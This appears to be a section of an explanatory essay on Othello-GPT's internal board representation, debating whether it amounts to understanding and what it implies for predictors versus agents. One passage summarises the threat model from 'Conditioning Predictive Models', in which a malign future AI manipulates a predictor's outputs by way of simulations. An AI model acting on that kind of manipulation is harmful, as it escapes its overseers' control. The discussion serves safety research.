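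Whether a world model amounts to understanding depends on what "understanding" means. Ng discusses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese handles Chinese text by following a rulebook, and the reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese even if the person does not. The Othello result adds to the thought experiment by showing that the "rulebook" contains a usable record of what the symbols are about. Searle could answer that this record is also made of symbols.

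The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was also impressed by the original paper. He predicted that the probe was working on top of a linear representation, which is a claim about how the network encodes the board. Neither his reaction nor his prediction shows that he agreed with Ng about understanding.

### Could the legal moves explain everything?

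*Large language models learn to represent the world*, a January 2023 summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, included an objection that its author could not refute. The set of legal moves usually reveals a good deal about the board, so a probe can partly reconstruct the board from any network that can work out the legal moves. Editing the network through such a probe might change its list of legal moves directly, without involving an internal board. If so, the probes and edits would add little evidence beyond the fact that the network makes legal moves.

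Later work gives two reasons to reject this explanation. The first is that late in a game, there are far too few possible sets of legal moves to determine the colours of the discs. After 50 moves, the board has 54 discs and ten empty squares, so there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of legal moves. A probe that relied only on the legal moves would do badly on such boards, yet the best linear mine/theirs probes are about 99.5% accurate overall, or about one wrong square in every three boards.

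The other reason comes from the linear edits, in which Nanda and colleagues turned over a disc by adding a vector that depended only on the square and the desired state. If the vector for D4 encoded the legality of particular moves, adding it would add or remove the same moves from the network's predictions in every position. But turning over the disc on D4 can make C4 illegal in one position and leave it legal in another, where C4 also traps a disc along a different line. The network's predictions changed to match the legal moves in each position.

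A later review of the summary called the result good evidence that even small transformers can build internal models that "aren't just symbol-pushing".

### Mitchell's changes of mind

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell writes that the original paper did not impress her, because the nonlinear probes might have computed the board themselves. (The control with an untrained network had partly addressed this concern.) She reconsidered after the linear-probe result, which she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove.

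The evidence for a bag of heuristics then made her doubtful again. By a world model she means something causal, abstract and easy to use, like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that shows where the planets will be. She accepts that Othello-GPT's board is causal and relevant to its task. But if the network computes the board from many local rules, she thinks it is more like Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions. She concludes that there is still no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models.

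Mitchell suspects that people form compact models because their working memory, speed and energy are limited and their surroundings keep changing. A large network can instead store an enormous number of specialized rules. This fits with a worry raised by the researchers who found Othello-GPT's heuristics, which is that the network is far too big for its task. One way to test the idea would be to train smaller networks and see whether their rules become more general.

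One of her examples is less convincing. She says the network's rules can't easily be adapted to a ten-by-ten board. But Othello-GPT has no tokens for the 36 extra squares, so it could not play on such a board even if it used one compact algorithm. A fairer test would add the tokens, train the network further, and measure how many games it needs compared with a new network.

Ng and Mitchell disagree partly about the facts, since Ng credits the network with having found the rules and Mitchell doubts that it has anything so general. They also have different standards for what counts as a world model. The internal board meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, which does not require the network to compute the board compactly.

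### A climate model and its jet streams

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give "understanding" a more definite meaning. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds. Conceptual understanding means recognizing the same thing under many descriptions. State-of-the-world understanding means representing facts and tracking changes. Principled understanding means finding a compact rule that ties many facts together. Othello-GPT is their main example of tracking changes.

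They also consider an objection from an anonymous reviewer. A climate model contains jet streams, and a suitable classifier could find them, although none of the model's variables stands for one. People would not say that the climate model understands jet streams, so the reviewer asks why they should say that Othello-GPT understands the board.

Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT's board is much more orderly than the objection assumes. Linear probes can read it, and there are signs that the directions for the squares are arranged like the squares on the board. An ordinary program, by contrast, might store two neighbouring squares at unrelated memory addresses. Lee and colleagues' factored probe, whose square vectors preserve rows and columns, has since strengthened the evidence for this spatial arrangement.

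These replies show that the board is more than a by-product that only a clever classifier could extract. They do not fully meet the objection, because a climate model has similar properties. The average eastward wind over a given region and height is a weighted sum of the model's variables, so a linear probe could detect a strong jet stream. The model's grid preserves the geometry of the Earth, and if scientists change the winds in the model, the simulated weather responds. The obvious remaining difference is that people wrote the physics into the climate model, while Othello-GPT learned its board from examples. Researchers cannot use probes to determine whether that difference matters for understanding.

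The comparison with a climate model is more useful for the question of agency. A climate model represents the state of the atmosphere and computes how that state will change, which is more than anyone has found inside Othello-GPT, but it has no goals.

### Using a map and making one

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) accepts Ng's claim that Othello-GPT has an internal board and asks what else follows from it. In Wu's example, two systems have the same accurate map of six places and use the same procedure to find routes. They give identical answers to every question about the map, including questions about routes the mapmaker never considered. Both then receive reports of which of the 15 possible connections among six places exist in a different environment. One system records the reports as a new map, while the other keeps its old map. No further questions about the old map could have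 revealed this difference.

Wu makes a similar distinction between learning from descriptions and learning from examples. A system might be able to apply any rule it is given, yet be unable to infer the same rule from labelled examples, even when only one rule fits them.

The edits justify saying that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it. They do not show that the finished network could infer the rules of another game from examples, choose moves to learn more about that game, or remember what it had learned. The training process, rather than the finished network, produced the board representation from examples. Wu does not accuse Ng of confusing the two. Ng's claim holds if "understanding" means using the board representation, but it needs more evidence if "understanding" includes the ability to learn about unfamiliar worlds.

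Wu may even give the network slightly too much credit. Wu's framework classes Othello-GPT with systems that apply a structure by a method whose correctness is established. The route finder in Wu's example qualifies because breadth-first search provably finds a shortest route on any accurate map. Nobody has a comparable argument for Othello-GPT's mixture of rules, so confidence that it will handle a new board rests mostly on the thousands of boards researchers have tried.

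Wu's subject is learning, but the example also distinguishes the parts of a planner. The map user has a map and a search procedure, and it has no destination until somebody asks for a route. The experiments on Othello-GPT have established only the equivalent of the map, which is an internal representation of the board.

### Possible, but how common?

Nanda, whose linear probes had changed Mitchell's mind, was more cautious than Ng about what the result meant for language models. He headed one section of his write-up "This is not about world models". He thought the original paper showed convincingly that next-token prediction *can* produce a world model, which he already believed. He was unsure how much it showed about what happens in practice, and wanted to use Othello-GPT mainly to test methods of understanding networks.

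A language model can often use simpler methods that take less computation than a world model. To continue a chess game, for instance, a model could find where a piece stands by looking up that piece's most recent move in the text instead of maintaining a board.

Nanda adds that if a language model does contain a world model, it is probably one circuit among many. A prompt can activate other circuits, and the model may then write something that contradicts its world model. An absurd answer and a series of legal chess moves are therefore both weak evidence about whether a language model has a world model, so researchers have to examine its internals.

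The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes later work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes on the language model Llama-2 to recover the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events. This shows that training on ordinary text can produce something like a map. These facts hardly change, though, so the result is weaker evidence about whether language models keep track of changing situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that a model recovers the structure of a world to the extent that its training data require it. Random Othello games cover the game thoroughly, while people write only about the parts of the world they find worth describing.

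### Knowledge without aims

Both sides of the debate about tools and agents could fit the board into their position. The most developed view on the tool side came from janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, who proposed in September 2022 that networks trained on prediction are *simulators* rather than agents.

In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) hypothesize that a model trained strongly enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced the text. The things it simulates, called *simulacra*, can be agents, such as a speaker who urges an audience to recycle, or non-agents, such as a forest with a stream. Another hypothesis from janus is that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill. The hero of a story wants to survive, but the predictor will still supply enemies because stories tend to have them.

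The simulator view did not come from the Othello result. Janus described it a month before the Othello paper appeared, and *Taming Simulators* does not cite that paper. A later review by the same two researchers, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), makes the connection. It restates the simulation hypothesis and lists the Othello and chess boards among the early evidence about the world models that prediction produces.

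Othello-GPT's internal board partly supports the hypothesis that predictors learn to simulate the process behind their data. It shows that a predictor can represent the hidden state of that process. Simulation would also require computing each state from the previous one, whereas Othello-GPT seems to recompute each board from the list of moves.

The board also provides little evidence about agents with different objectives, since the random games contained none. The championship games would be a better test, because Black and White want opposite results and one network has to predict both. A network that favoured Black would predict White's moves badly. Even this test would not rule out an aim of the network's own, because a network that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" could always favour the player about to move, a single objective that works for both sides.

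People who want to keep AI systems as tools can make a good argument from Othello-GPT. The network gives correct answers about boards that no game can reach, so what it learned extends beyond the games it was trained on. Nothing in its training favored one outcome over another. A player can use it to explore possible moves and still make the choice themselves. This division also makes mistakes easier to trace. Chu and colleagues warn that people who do not keep world models and planners separate can no longer tell whether a failure came from wrong predictions, a wrong objective or a poor search.

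*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines a safety strategy of this kind, which relies on powerful predictors to avoid training agents. It also explains why a predictor without aims might still be dangerous. A predictor with a detailed model of the world may assign some probability to its observations coming from a simulation, and might then predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly intervene. A malign future AI running such simulations could exploit this to influence the predictor's output almost at will. Getting a predictor to take this possibility into account but reject it seems to require training "something more like an agent", which the strategy was meant to avoid.

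The paper mentions the hope that a network will not use capacity to represent an idea that doesn't improve its predictions. Othello offers modest support for this. When Brodjian and colleagues simplified the game so that a disc's colour no longer mattered, their network kept no colour representation that they could edit. But colour could not have improved that network's predictions, whereas a predictor of the real world might do better by reasoning about where its data come from.

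### One part of a planner, already built

The distinction between a world model and a planner also helps people who argue that agents are a concern. As Chu and colleagues point out, different planners can use the same world model, whether to predict the effect of one action, the course of a long sequence, or what would happen if some fact were different. People with this concern can therefore see Othello-GPT's board as progress on one of the components that Yudkowsky listed in 2012, with only an objective and a search still to add.

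*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes a game-playing agent built on this plan. It uses a language model to predict what each possible action would lead to:

(C, ŝ′, r̂) ~ p(· | *s*, *a*, G).

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is an action under consideration, and G is the agent's current understanding of the rules. The language model writes out its reasoning C, then predicts in ordinary language the next state ŝ′ and the immediate reward r̂. The agent repeats this for each action and compares the results.

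The predicted reward strengthens the argument. What counts as winning is a fact about a game, so a good predictor can learn it too. The planner then only has to pick the action with the highest predicted reward and needs no separate description of the objective. Othello-GPT could not supply a predicted reward because it outputs only moves, but a language model can describe what almost any person would count as success.

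*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a single predictor can learn both what actions do and which actions to take. Trained on sequences of alternating states and actions, it learns p(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), a world model, and p(*a* | *s*), a policy. The two can be close in Othello, where predicting Black's next move means modelling what Black tends to do, and predicting White's reply means modelling a consequence of that move. The paper cites Othello-GPT as evidence that such models acquire world representations, but cautions that predicting plausible sequences does not guarantee accurate predictions of what each action would cause.

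That caution is important for planning because a planner has to evaluate moves that good players would avoid. When Vafa, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the championship model's choices with random ones, the model usually went on to make illegal moves. A planner built on it would therefore soon be choosing between simulated games that broke the rules. The synthetic model did well on the same test and would support a planner much better.

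The search is also difficult to add because the number of lines of play grows quickly with depth. With about nine legal moves per turn, looking four moves ahead takes some 6,600 lines, and looking ten moves ahead takes about 3.5 billion. Yudkowsky's list accordingly called for a planning element that finds a good action without trying them all. A predictor of skilled players can also help with this. If the planner follows only the two moves the predictor rates most likely at each turn, looking ten moves ahead takes 1,024 lines. This is the best reason to think that predicting people brings a system closer to planning than predicting random games does.

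A planner of this kind uses only the network's outputs, so it would work just as well with any equally accurate predictor, whether or not that predictor had an internal board. The internal board matters to the argument because it helps explain why the synthetic model's predictions remain accurate in unfamiliar positions.

### Predictors that act

By 2026 such systems were in ordinary use. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a *harness*, the code that writes its prompts, calls outside tools, stores its notes and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each step. Some of these systems also use predictions to plan. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reviews agents that simulate web pages before acting on them, and an agent called Imagine-then-Plan that chooses how far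 ahead to predict.

Developers also train language models further, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, to act as assistants. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that these models predicted ordinary text consistently worse than the models they came from, and that training them on prediction again did not fully close the gap. The paper describes this as a possible trade-off between modelling the world and acting in it.

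The trade-off concerns a model's output probabilities, which can get worse while its internal world model stays intact. Suppose further training taught Othello-GPT to give one good move a probability of 96% in a position with five legal moves, and the other four 1% each. Its expected loss on random games would rise from 1.61 to 3.69 in that position, even if it still represented the board perfectly. Reinforcement learning also doesn't necessarily produce an agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* mentions work that uses reinforcement learning to make a model predict the next state more accurately.

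These developments settle the practical part of the dispute that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky began in 2012. A model that learned by prediction can answer a question and leave the decision to the user, but people can also turn it into an agent with a harness, further training or both. Whether it acts as a tool or an agent depends largely on what people build around it and what they reward.

They do not settle what is inside a predictor before anyone adds these things. There are at least three ways to turn Othello-GPT into an agent that tries to win:

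| Method | Does it change the network's weights? | Where moves could be compared |
|---|---|---|
| An outside program tries moves on the network and scores the results | No | In the program |
| The network learns from rewards to write out lines of play before it moves | Yes | In the written lines |
| The network learns from rewards to choose a winning move in a single pass | Yes | In its activations, or nowhere if it learns rules of thumb |

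In the first case, the agent would look ahead even though its network was the one Li and colleagues trained, unchanged. In the other two, good play would show that the network had learned something from the rewards, but not whether training on prediction had already produced some of the planning.

Researchers have little evidence for deciding between such cases in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* tabulates what is known about world models at the levels of behaviour, internal representation and mechanism. For language models on their own, there is evidence at all three levels, with the Othello experiments among the main examples. For language models acting as agents, the table lists only a few behavioural studies and leaves the other two entries blank. The textbook also notes that an agent can keep its map of the world in a file or a program, where people can read it without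 a probe.

Researchers could test what reinforcement learning adds by running the same probes and edits on a language model before and after that training, with the harness switched off both times. If editing a planned action already changed the earlier model's choices, prediction alone had produced some planning. If the edits worked only on the later model, the planning probably came from the rewards. However, the earlier model might have represented its plans in a form that the probes missed, as Li and colleagues' linear probes missed Othello-GPT's board.
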